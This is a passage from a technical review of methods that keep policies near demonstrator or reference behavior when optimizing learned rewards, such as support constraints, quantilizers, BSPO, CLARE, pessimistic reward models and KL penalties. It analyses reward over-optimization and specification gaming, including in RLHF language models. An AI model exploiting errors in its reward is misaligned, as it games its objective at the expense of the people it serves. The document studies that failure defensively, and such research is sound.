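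Their experiment with imperfect demonstrations has a similar limitation. The dataset held 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ strongly outperformed this demonstrator, while cloning and two standard reinforcement learning algorithms did poorly. But the true reward was available to separate the expert's actions from the random ones. A demonstrator that acts at random gives some support to nearly every action, so a policy optimizing a wrong learned reward would have had many bad actions to choose from.

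For tasks with a limited list of actions, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) replaces the candidates with an explicit threshold $\tau$ on an action's probability relative to the most likely action:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'\mid s)}>\tau.$$

In the truck example this ratio is 0.43 for B and 0.0014 for C, so any $\tau$ between them works. The relative form always leaves at least one action available, whereas an absolute threshold of 0.01 would forbid every action in a state where the demonstrator spreads its choices evenly over 1,000 actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the hard cutoff also limits the algorithm, because no amount of data lets it discover an action the demonstrator never takes.

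BEAR, the algorithm of Kumar and colleagues, compares samples. It draws a few actions from the policy and a few from a model of the data, and limits the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,i'}k(x_i,x_{i'})-\frac2{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)+\frac1{m^2}\sum_{j,j'}k(y_j,y_{j'}),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two sets of actions and the kernel $k$ is large for similar actions and small for different ones. They maximize value subject to an average MMD of at most 0.05.

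With unlimited samples, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it constrains the frequencies of actions as well as the support. In simulations, Kumar and colleagues found that MMD computed from few samples could not be used to distinguish the data's distribution from a uniform one over the same support, and BEAR did slightly better with 4 samples than with 10. MMD therefore acts as a support constraint only because small samples make the estimate imprecise. It also depends only weakly on how rare an action is. With a kernel that is 1 for identical actions and 0 otherwise, the exact MMD from the truck driver is 0.99 for a policy that always takes B and 1.26 for one that always takes the much rarer C, while the corresponding KL divergences are 1.2 and 6.9.

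In the BEAR experiments on data from a partly trained policy, an MMD constraint beat a KL constraint, even when the KL version was fully tuned by hand. BCQ often scored about the same as plain behavior cloning in those experiments. The later BRAC comparison found no consistent advantage for MMD over KL, so we need evidence from other methods to support the claim that constraining a policy to the demonstrator's support works better than matching the demonstrator's action frequencies.

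*Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces SPOT, which estimates the density of the demonstrator's actions explicitly. The exact constraint would require that density to exceed a threshold in every state, which means an enormous or infinite number of constraints. SPOT replaces them with a single one on the average and then turns that into a penalty. For a policy that chooses one action per state, the objective becomes

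$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))+\lambda\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(\pi(s)\mid s)\big].$$

This relaxation loses the main advantage of a hard threshold. For the truck driver, the policy picks C if $\lambda$ is below about 0.53, B if it is between 0.53 and 1.18, and A above that. If the learned reward of C were 50 instead of 5, no value of $\lambda$ would produce B, and the policy would switch directly from C to A at a $\lambda$ of about 7.5.

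*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) returns to applying no penalty within the support, where an action's density is above the threshold, and applies a fixed penalty everywhere else. This makes the method more sensitive to estimation error than SPOT, whose penalty changes gradually, because a small error near the threshold switches the whole penalty on or off. The method estimates the density with a diffusion model because variational autoencoders made considerable errors.

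### How wide a support to allow

Kumar and colleagues express the choice of threshold as a trade-off. Let $\Pi$ be the set of allowed policies. The eventual gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible value is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\right].$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the error in the critic's updates, averaged over recorded states for the worst allowed policy. $C(\Pi)$ measures how far the allowed policies can take the learner from the data, and $\alpha(\Pi)$ measures what it loses if the best policy is not allowed. Lowering $\epsilon$ allows more policies, which raises $C$ and lowers $\alpha$. A positive threshold $\epsilon$ provably keeps $C$ finite as long as the demonstrator visits every state that the allowed policies can reach.

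"Best possible" in this bound means best according to the reward in use. The bound leaves out the separate loss caused by errors in the learned reward, which is a reason to choose a higher threshold than the bound alone would suggest.

The bound on states can also be very loose. Like an action penalty, a support constraint on actions doesn't stop small effects from accumulating. In the made-up patient example, a threshold of 0.005 allows the harmful action, which the reference policy takes 1% of the time. If the new policy takes it immediately, the discounted share of time spent ill rises from 50% to 99%.

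### Demonstrators who vary in some states and not in others

The strongest case for support constraints comes from datasets in which the demonstrator's behavior varies more in some states than in others. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) describes these datasets as heteroskedastic and probably common in practice. They need a loose constraint in some states and a tight one in others, but a penalty for departing from the demonstrator's action frequencies has the same strength in every state.

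Imagine a driver on two roads. On a wide, empty road the driver uses ten speeds equally often. One of them is better than the rest by 1, and the learned reward gets this right. On a narrow mountain road the driver keeps to the middle 99.5% of the time and drifts toward the edge 0.5% of the time. The learned reward wrongly rates drifting 1 higher. A single KL weight now has to serve both roads:

| Constraint | Best speed on the wide road | Drifting on the mountain road |
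|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 10% | 0.5% |
| KL penalty, $\beta=1$ | 23% | 1.3% |
| KL penalty, $\beta=0.23$ | 90% | 28% |
| Support threshold 0.01 | 100% | 0% |

The penalty either prevents most of the gain on the wide road or sends the car toward the edge on the mountain road. The threshold avoids both problems because the driver's varied speeds on the wide road are evidence that many speeds are acceptable there.

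*Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* proposes ReDS, which reweights the data distribution to turn a constraint on frequencies into one on support. The paper adds ReDS to conservative Q-learning, an algorithm that lowers the estimated value of actions unlike the recorded ones. It reports, from theory and experiments, that ordinary frequency constraints can be highly ineffective on heteroskedastic data. ReDS requires some extra computation to estimate an additional distribution, and the paper leaves open whether support constraints are less sensitive to their settings than frequency constraints.

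When a recording shows varied choices, some may have been acceptable only under conditions that the recording omits. The driver may have overtaken only after seeing an empty oncoming lane. If the recorded state omits that lane, the driver appears to overtake 30% of the time in the same situation. A policy that copies this rate will sometimes collide. The support constraint also allows a policy that always overtakes, which will collide much more often.

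### Quantilizers

A threshold makes each action either free or forbidden. An alternative is to limit how much the policy may multiply an action's probability. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a method of this kind by its researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer ranks actions by the learned reward, takes the top fraction $q$ of the demonstrator's behavior, and samples from that fraction in the demonstrator's own proportions. Its probabilities are

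$$\pi_q(a)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/q & \text{above the cutoff,}\\ \text{whatever is left over} & \text{at the cutoff,}\\ 0 & \text{below it.}\end{cases}$$

For the truck driver with $q=0.3$, the top 30% consists of C, with probability 0.001, and B, with probability 0.299. The quantilizer therefore takes C one time in 300 and B otherwise, for a true reward of about 1.96.

The guarantee has a short proof. The action at the cutoff gets only part of its probability divided by $q$, so $\pi_q(a)\le\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/q$ for every action. Let $c(a)\ge0$ be the harm an action does, which nobody needs to know. Then

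$$\sum_a\pi_q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the demonstrator's, and no other policy with this guarantee for every possible harm achieves a higher learned reward. Because the harm could be 1 for any single action and 0 for all others, the guarantee requires that the policy multiply each action's probability by at most $1/q$. Under this limit, the policy maximizes the learned reward by raising the probabilities of the highest-reward actions first.

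With a finite list of actions, a support threshold $\epsilon$ gives a guarantee of the same form, with $1/\epsilon$ in place of $1/q$, because no allowed action can become more than $1/\epsilon$ times as likely as under the demonstrator. With a threshold of 0.01, harm is therefore only guaranteed to be at most 100 times the demonstrator's.

A quantilizer's KL divergence from the demonstrator is at most $\log(1/q)$, which is 1.2 here. The converse does not hold. A policy with a KL of 1.2 may have multiplied some action's probability by far more than $e^{1.2}\approx3.3$, as these four policies show:

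| Policy | KL | Probability of C | Largest multiplication of any action's probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support threshold 0.01 | 1.21 | 0 | 3.3 | 2.00 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.3$ | 1.20 | 0.3% | 3.3 | 1.96 |
| Chi-squared penalty at its best | 1.21 | 1.3% | 13 | 1.84 |
| KL penalty | 1.21 | 22% | 220 | −0.85 |

Policies at the same distance from the demonstrator can carry very different risks. The KL-penalized policy achieves the highest learned reward possible at this distance, and it does so by using C.

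The quantilizer also needs less careful tuning. It earns more than the driver for any $q$ between about 0.017 and 1, which corresponds to KL divergences of up to about 1.3, whereas the KL-penalized policy starts earning less than the driver at a KL divergence of 0.11. But this example favors the quantilizer because the only harmful action is very rare. In the example with short and long gaps, a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ always leaves a short gap and does exactly twice the demonstrator's harm, the most the guarantee permits.

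Long tasks weaken the guarantee if the quantilizer works one decision at a time. Over ten decisions with $q=0.3$, a particular sequence can become up to $0.3^{-10}$, or about 170,000, times as likely. The total harm stays within $1/q$ times the demonstrator's only if each decision causes harm separately from the others. Ranking whole trajectories keeps the factor at $1/q$ in all cases. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly, along with settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

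Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea on human demonstrations with hand-written rewards. His analysis splits the true reward into the given reward and an unknown remainder. If the remainder is never positive and costs the demonstrator at most $k$ on average, the quantilizer's true reward is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[\hat R]-\frac kq.$$

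For the truck driver $k$ is 0.015, so the bound at $q=0.3$ is $2.01-0.05=1.96$, exactly what the quantilizer earns. Requiring that the remainder is never positive means the reward may overrate actions but not underrate them. If it can also underrate them without limit, large underestimates on some of the demonstrator's actions can cancel severe harm on others, so a small average error does not rule out severe harm. Carey shows that pure imitation is then the only policy with any guarantee. Rewards inferred from demonstrations do not meet the condition by default because they err in both directions.

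In the experiments, the quantilizers ranked whole recorded trajectories by the hand-written reward and cloned the best ones. The three tasks were driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. In all three, the quantilizers beat a policy trained only to maximize the hand-written reward. In the hopping task, that policy leaned forward and fell over. Cloning only the top 1% of hopping recordings did substantially better than cloning all of them, but cloning larger fractions brought little improvement. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than cloning everything.

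Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. It also had just 380 recordings, so the top 1% is about four games. A small $q$ discards most of the data, and the resulting cloning errors may outweigh the benefit of better selection.

### A support rule for language models

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on support constraints and wrong rewards. The reward was learned from preferences, and another model judged the results. The paper's method, BSPO, treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and measures support against the text used to train the reward model, not against the policy's starting point. When a reward is inferred from demonstrations, the demonstrations serve as both the reward's training data and the policy's starting point.

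BSPO changes the rule for updating value estimates. Write $\pi_{\text{data}}$ for the distribution of the next token in the reward model's training text, and $r_{\min}$ for the lowest possible reward. The modified Bellman operator is

$$\mathcal T Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q(s',a')] & \text{if }\pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)>0,\\[2pt] r_{\min}/(1-\gamma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

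The upper line is the usual update. The lower line gives an unsupported token the worst possible value, an extreme form of pessimism. A supported token also loses value if the policy is likely to follow it with unsupported ones. Once the policy uses only supported tokens, the modification no longer affects their values. Dai and colleagues prove that repeated exact updates lead to the supported policy with the highest learned return. A KL penalty also discourages changes among well-supported tokens.

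A network that estimates $\pi_{\text{data}}$ never outputs exactly zero, so probabilities below some threshold have to count as zero. The experiments used a threshold of 0.0001. Thresholds of 0.00001 and 0.000001 also worked, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed improvement. The working range is wide, spanning a factor of 100, but it comes from one set of models, and finding it required the gold reward.

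One experiment tested whether support predicts where the reward is reliable. It paired each response a policy produced during training with the starting model's response to the same prompt. In one run, the smaller proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs when the new response contained only supported tokens and on 58.10% when it contained an unsupported one, where guessing would give 50%. Two other runs gave 71.56% against 62.25% and 74.81% against 59.01%, so the gap appeared in all three runs but varied in size by a factor of almost two. The proxy was also wrong on about a quarter of the supported pairs, and a support constraint leaves a policy free to exploit those errors.

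The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter starting policy. BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies, and its gold reward kept rising while most of the alternatives declined. Dai and colleagues also ran KL-penalized training with several penalty weights. With this method, gold reward rose reliably only near the starting model and fell at distances where BSPO's was still rising. As in the truck example, the amount of movement matters less than which actions gain probability. BSPO's published pseudocode also retains a KL penalty, so the support rule can be added to the usual constraint.

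Another test used GPT-4o in place of human raters. BSPO's final model won 61.5% of comparisons with the starting model, while a policy trained on the lowest score from several reward models won 51.8% and one trained without protection won 46.8%. The test did not include a KL-penalized policy.

These results may not fully carry over to rewards inferred from demonstrations. In that setting, a recorded mistake counts as supported once it clears the threshold, and no rater has marked it as a mistake.

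## Can the caution be built into the learned reward instead?

BSPO keeps a policy near the data by giving unsupported tokens the lowest possible value. Similarly, if the learned reward is low wherever the data are thin, an optimizer should stay near the data even without a penalty or threshold on the policy.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a simple version, though its experiments do not use it. The reward network trains with an extra loss,

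$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim p}[\hat R(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[\hat R(s,a)],$$

where $p$ generates states and actions from outside the dataset. Minimizing the loss lowers the reward on those pairs. Without the second term, the network could simply lower every reward, including those of recorded actions.

In the truck example, the learned reward for overtaking on a blind bend (C) is too high by 15, but lowering it by just over 3 is enough to make an unconstrained optimizer overtake on a clear stretch (B) every time and earn 2. Suppose the correction subtracts $\kappa/\sqrt n$ from the reward of an action with $n$ recordings, the usual form for sampling error. If C appears once in 1,000 recorded decisions, any $\kappa$ between about 3.2 and 50 leads the policy to B. SPOT's penalty on log-probability did so only for weights between 0.53 and 1.18. The correction works over a wider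 range because it hardly distinguishes between two common actions.

More data can undo this protection. With 100,000 recordings, C appears about 100 times. At $\kappa=10$, the correction then subtracts only 1 from C's reward, and the policy returns to C. The correction relies on errors shrinking as data accumulate, which is true of sampling error but not of errors caused by a wrong model of the demonstrator.

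### How CLARE makes a reward cautious

CLARE, an algorithm by Yue and colleagues, uses expert recordings and a second, lower-quality dataset that may be much larger. The second dataset reveals little about the demonstrator's aims, but it shows the results of more actions.

1. Train several neural networks on all the data to predict the next state. Each predicts a bell curve, and the widest curve gives the uncertainty $c(s,a)$.
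2. Give each recorded state-action pair a weight $w(s,a)$, which depends on whether $c(s,a)$ is below a threshold $u$.
3. Run the current policy in the learned dynamics model, and adjust the reward to reduce
$$Z_w\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\mu_\pi}[\hat R]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\mu_E}[\hat R]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\mu_D}[w\hat R]+Z_w\,\psi(\hat R).$$
4. Improve the policy in the model using the new reward, with a bonus for randomness, and go back to step 3.

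Here $\hat\mu_\pi$ is the policy's occupancy measure in the model, $\tilde\mu_E$ is the distribution of the expert recordings, and $\tilde\mu_D$ is the distribution of both datasets combined. The first term lowers the reward wherever the policy goes in the model, and the next two raise it on recorded behavior. The last term keeps rewards small, and the experiments use $\psi(\hat R)=\hat R^2$. $Z_w=1+\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\mu_D}[w]$ balances the terms.

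The weights remove expert pairs whose uncertainty exceeds $u$ and spread their share evenly over the well-modeled pairs in both datasets. Suppose each dataset has 5,000 pairs, and the model is too uncertain about 1,000 in each. The removed expert pairs held 20% of the expert weight. Half of that goes to the remaining expert pairs and half to the lower-quality data, which gives 90% expert behavior and 10% lower-quality behavior.

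Yue and colleagues prove that the procedure seeks a policy whose occupancy measure in the model is close to

$$\frac{\tilde\mu_E+w\,\tilde\mu_D}{Z_w},$$

a blend of the expert data and the combined data. With $\psi(\hat R)=\hat R^2$, the measure of closeness is a chi-squared distance. The policy's objective in step 4 contains no distance from the data, but the reward updates in step 3 create one.

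CLARE's implementation also adds a behavior cloning term to the policy's objective, which is equivalent to a forward KL penalty on part of the dataset. Yue and colleagues found that this term sped up training, though it has no theoretical guarantee. Because the term is included, CLARE's main results do not show what a cautious reward achieves alone.

### What the return bound guarantees

If true rewards lie between −1 and 1, the policy's shortfall against the expert satisfies

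$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi_E,R)-J(\pi,R)\le{}&\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\mu_\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(T,\hat T)\big]\\
&+2D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat\mu_\pi,\tilde\mu_E)+2D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\tilde\mu_E,\mu_E).
\end{aligned}$$

Total variation, $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions, so it lies between 0 and 1. The top line measures the error of the learned dynamics $\hat T$ against the true dynamics $T$ where the policy goes. The bottom line's left term is the policy's distance from the expert recordings, and its right term is the recordings' distance from the expert's real behavior $\mu_E$. Only more recordings can reduce the right term.

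The shortfall cannot exceed 2, because $J$ is an average of rewards. At $\gamma=0.99$ the bound multiplies model error by 198, so it becomes uninformative once the average model error reaches about 1%.

The bound does not involve the learned reward. It holds for any policy, however it was trained, and shows that a policy close to the expert performs nearly as well. It gives no reason to expect the policy to outperform the expert.

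### CLARE on simulated robots

Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on four robots, with three datasets of 10,000 steps for each: one all expert, one half expert and half medium-quality, and one half expert and half random. The scores are average returns over seven seeds.

| Robot | Expert | CLARE, expert data | CLARE, expert and medium | CLARE, expert and random | Best alternative, expert and random |
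|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 5,010 | 4,991 | 3,613 | 2,874 | 257 |
| Hopper | 3,603 | 2,605 | 2,135 | 1,892 | 524 |
| Ant | 5,173 | 3,940 | 3,879 | 1,960 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,749 | 4,975 | 4,889 | 1,114 | 124 |

CLARE beat all five alternatives on 11 of the 12 datasets but never exceeded the expert. We can't tell from the table whether the lower-quality data helped, because no test used 5,000 expert steps alone. In a separate test with 10,000 expert steps, lowering $u$, which makes CLARE more conservative, improved performance. But that test had no lower-quality data, so a lower $u$ could only move weight from some expert steps to others.

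*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* reports much worse results for CLARE. The experiments used 5,000 expert steps alongside far larger datasets of lower or mixed quality, some with about a million steps or more. On HalfCheetah, CLARE scored between 437 and 841, while the paper's method, Offline ML-IRL, scored between 7,641 and 11,231. CLARE also did far worse on Walker2d but was competitive on Hopper.

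The paper's explanation is that CLARE matches the distribution of all the data and so copies low-quality behavior when that dominates. This is plausible because, when the second dataset is so large, nearly all the weight removed from uncertain expert steps goes to it. But it cannot be the whole explanation. The medium-quality HalfCheetah data score about 4,670 in Yue and colleagues' table, so a faithful copy of them would have scored far above 841. Model error or poor tuning probably contributed.

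The baseline scores also differ between the two papers. Plain cloning from 10,000 expert steps on HalfCheetah scored 242 in CLARE's experiments and 4,936 in Offline ML-IRL's. Differences in data selection and tuning are evidently large enough to change which method looks best.

### Uncertainty about the dynamics is not uncertainty about the reward

Offline ML-IRL trains its policy on $\hat R(s,a)+U(s,a)$, where $U$ is negative and grows in size with the dynamics model's uncertainty. It then adjusts $\hat R$ so that the resulting policy makes the expert's actions likely. Kang points out that such a penalty could be added to any method for estimating the reward. But someone who reuses $\hat R$ without $U$ loses the caution. When Offline ML-IRL's learned reward was transferred to another dataset, the new policy was also trained with a penalty for model uncertainty.

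The theoretical paper *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) uses a similar correction, subtracting enough from the recovered reward to cover the possible error in the predicted value of the next state. The corrected reward cannot exceed the reward that the same calculation would give with the true dynamics. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an alternative from offline reinforcement learning: training the policy against the worst plausible dynamics in unfamiliar states. This performed about as well as uncertainty penalties and needed much less tuning.

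All of these methods guard against errors about where actions lead, but they can miss errors about whether the outcome is good. Suppose CLARE's second dataset comes from reckless drivers who often overtake on blind bends. The model then predicts the consequences of C accurately and with low uncertainty, so C incurs no penalty. CLARE may even give those recordings a positive weight, which raises the reward for C.

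Kim and colleagues restrict the reward more directly. Their 2026 offline algorithm keeps all reward values between 0 and 1 and penalizes reward functions under which a demonstrator falls too far short of optimal. The bounds limit how much the learned reward can overrate an action, but C could still receive the highest reward.

### Putting the caution in the values

Park's BiCQL-ML makes the action values cautious and then derives the reward from them. It alternates two steps. The first fits $Q$ under the current reward by minimizing

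$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-\hat R(s,a)-\gamma V(s'))^2\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}-Q(s,a)\Big],$$

with $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. The second moves $\hat R(s,a)$ toward $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$.

The $\alpha$ term comes from conservative Q-learning. It lowers the values of all actions in a state and raises the value of the recorded one. It is exactly the cloning loss, because $Q(s,a)-\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}$ is the log-probability that a noisily rational policy takes the recorded action.

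Without the cloning loss, an exact fit would make $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ equal to the current reward, and the reward would never change, so everything the method learns about the demonstrator's preferences comes through that loss. If both steps use the same data, the reward stops changing only when the noisily rational policy takes each action as often as it appears in the data.

Park proves that the alternation converges, but the proof assumes that each step responds only weakly to changes in the other. This assumption is hard to satisfy at $\gamma=0.99$, because a small change in the reward can change values by 100 times as much.

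The experiments are useful because the final policy was trained with no penalty for leaving the demonstrations. Park froze the learned reward and trained the policy on it in the live simulator with a standard algorithm. With one expert trajectory, BiCQL-ML outperformed cloning and two other imitation methods on three of four robots. One of those methods, ValueDICE, did slightly better on HalfCheetah, and with ten trajectories it came close to BiCQL-ML on Hopper. The comparison did not include CLARE or a less conservative version of BiCQL-ML, so it is unclear how much the caution contributed.

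Yue and colleagues also trained a policy on CLARE's frozen reward in the real environment. The policy learned well and more steadily than one trained on the true reward, which they attribute to the learned reward's penalties for risk. These two tests suggest that caution can remain in a reward after training. But CLARE directly lowers the reward only where its own policies went in the model, and a new policy may go elsewhere.

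### An offline algorithm inside the inference loop

Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for cautious values over cautious rewards. In their example, the learner makes a series of left or right turns, and the expert always goes left. With 20 turns there are about a million possible endings, and the learned reward may wrongly favor any of them. Even if the reward is low off the expert's path, a standard learner has to try the other paths to find that out, while cautious values rule them out in advance.

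The HyIRL algorithm trains the policy with an offline method on a pool of expert and learner data. It then adjusts the reward to separate the expert from the learner, runs the policy live, and adds the new data to the pool. The goal is to match the expert with fewer live runs, so the experiments do not test whether the final reward is safe to optimize later.

Wu and colleagues tried four offline algorithms on four robots and counted the iterations needed to reach 90% of expert performance and stay there for five iterations. In 14 of the 16 combinations, HyIRL was faster than an ordinary algorithm that also had the expert data. With conservative Q-learning, HyIRL reduced the average from 597 iterations to 107 on Walker2d and from 148 to 99 on Hopper. In a maze task, HyIRL reached 97% of expert performance, compared with 74% for cloning and 21% for the ordinary algorithm.

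The live runs may be essential. One baseline in CLARE's experiments put a pessimistic offline algorithm inside maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning without any live data. It scored no more than 114 on any of the 12 datasets. Yue and colleagues may not have tuned it as carefully as CLARE, but the gap between it and HyIRL is large.

Wu and colleagues also warn that pessimism may be wrong when the learner cannot reproduce the expert's behavior. If the expert relied on information the learner lacks, the learner may need to reach the same goal in a different way.

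### A pessimistic reward with and without a KL penalty

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of caution uses rewards learned from preferences. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimize

$$J(\pi_{\hat R},\hat R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\hat R)+\eta\,L(\hat R),$$

where $\pi_{\hat R}$ is the best-of-$n$ policy for the current reward and $L$ is the reward model's error on the human comparisons. In each round, the method samples answers, picks the one with the highest reward, and lowers its advantage over the reference policy's answer. The last term, with weight $\eta$, keeps the reward consistent with the comparisons.

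They then trained models with 1 billion parameters to summarize text, with and without a KL penalty. A larger language model compared the summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

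The KL penalty made the ordinary reward usable but lowered the win rate with the pessimistic one. The truck example shows why combining the penalty with a pessimistic reward can hurt. If the learned reward for C is lowered to its true value of −10, an unconstrained policy earns 2, but a policy kept near the driver's habits by a KL penalty with $\beta=2$ earns only about 1.41.

On summaries, the pessimistic reward alone beat the ordinary reward with a KL penalty by only 0.6 percentage points, too little to show which was better. The pessimistic reward had a clearer advantage in writing positive movie reviews, where it scored 98.3 against 91.8. The model that scored the reviews had also generated the preference labels, so the score was the true reward.

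The supporting theorem shows that the best-of-$n$ policy for the pessimistic reward performs comparably to any other best-of-$n$ policy that the data cover. With the 64 samples used in fine-tuning, such policies have a KL of at most about 3.2 from the model that generates the samples. The unpenalized policy in the bottom row of the table had a KL of 114 from the reference, so the theorem does not cover it and its success is an experimental result.

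The method is hard to transfer to demonstrations because it relies on human comparisons, which can show that some answers are better than the reference policy's. With only demonstrations, we have to assume something about how the demonstrator errs before we can rank any other behavior above the demonstrator's. Without that assumption, only the first two terms of the objective remain. When the demonstrator is the reference, those terms are the usual game of inverse reinforcement learning, which ends with the policy imitating the demonstrator.

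### The same constraint in another form

A KL penalty is itself a kind of pessimism about the reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove that maximizing a KL-penalized reward is equivalent to maximizing the worst reward in a certain set. For a single decision, the equivalence is

$$\max_\pi\big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big\}=\max_\pi\min_\Delta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R-\Delta],$$

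where $\Delta(a)$ is the amount taken off action $a$'s reward and must satisfy $\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}\le1$. The worst choice is $\Delta(a)=\beta\log(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$, whose average under the policy is exactly the KL penalty.

For the truck driver at $\beta=2$, the worst case lowers the reward of C by 3.6 and of B by 0.6, and raises that of staying behind the truck (A) by 0.4. All three actions then have a reward of about 1.37, so no change of policy would help. However, the set does not include the true reward, because it allows a reduction of at most $2\log1000\approx13.8$ for C and the real error is 15. The policy still beats the driver at this strength, but the worst-case argument does not guarantee it.

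Support constraints can also be expressed as changes to the reward. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that using only recorded actions in value updates, as BCQ does, amounts to giving every unrecorded state-action pair the minimum reward. For language models, *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) shows that a cloning loss acts as an implicit adversary that makes the reward pessimistic.

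A KL penalty and the method of Xu and colleagues differ mainly in which reward errors they guard against. A KL penalty allows for larger errors on rarer actions, whatever else the data show about them, while Xu and colleagues' method allows only for rewards consistent with the comparisons. If raters have clearly approved of a rare kind of answer, its pessimistic reward can stay high, and the policy can move far from the reference to produce it.

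There is much less scope for building caution into a reward learned from demonstrations. The main evidence about an action's reward is how often the demonstrator chose it, so the data are sparsest for behavior the demonstrator rarely shows. A cautious reward and a constrained policy therefore avoid much the same behavior. A cautious reward can allow more only if the reward network generalizes reliably from other states, or if people also label or compare behavior that is rare in the demonstrations.

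## When does staying close fail to prevent exploitation?

A KL constraint prevents exploitation only if exploiting the learned reward takes the policy far from the demonstrator, which isn't always the case. The learned reward may contain rare errors so large that a tiny change in behavior is enough to exploit them. The constraint also measures distance from the cloned policy, which may give some probability to behavior the demonstrator would never show.

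### Rare but enormous errors

Write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error $X$, and let $\bar F(x)$ be the probability that the error exceeds $x$ under the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues use the standard definition of a heavy-tailed distribution:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,\bar F(x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0.$$

When errors are heavy-tailed, the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential decay. Financial returns are a well-known example of heavy tails, while normal distributions have light tails.

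Suppose the error is at least 1 and exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. A policy copies the reference, except that it raises the probability of errors above some threshold:

| Threshold | Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | Gain in learned reward | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-2}$ | 15 | 0.15 | $10^5$ |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-18}$ | $10^{-4}$ | 150 | 0.003 | $10^{10}$ |
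| $10^9$ | $10^{-27}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 1,500 | 0.00005 | $10^{15}$ |

From each row to the next, the gain rises tenfold while the KL divergence shrinks by a factor of about 50 or more. If the policy exceeds the threshold with probability $p$ and the reference does so with probability $q$, the KL divergence is roughly $p\log(p/q)$. It shrinks because $p$ falls by a factor of 100 per row, while the logarithm grows only from 16 to 32 to 48. If the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same three KL divergences would allow gains of at most 0.55, 0.08 and 0.01.

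Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for any heavy-tailed distribution, any desired gain and any KL limit above zero. They call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. The policy in the bottom row acts like the reference in all but one case in a million. If the true reward has light tails, such a policy cannot earn noticeably more true reward than the reference. It earns less if the rare actions are harmful enough.

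This failure is specific to how KL treats large probability ratios. It still occurs when KL is measured on the states reached instead of the actions taken. The chi-squared divergence rises steeply down the table, so a limit on it would exclude these policies. A cap on how much the policy may multiply any action's probability, as in a quantilizer, would also exclude them.

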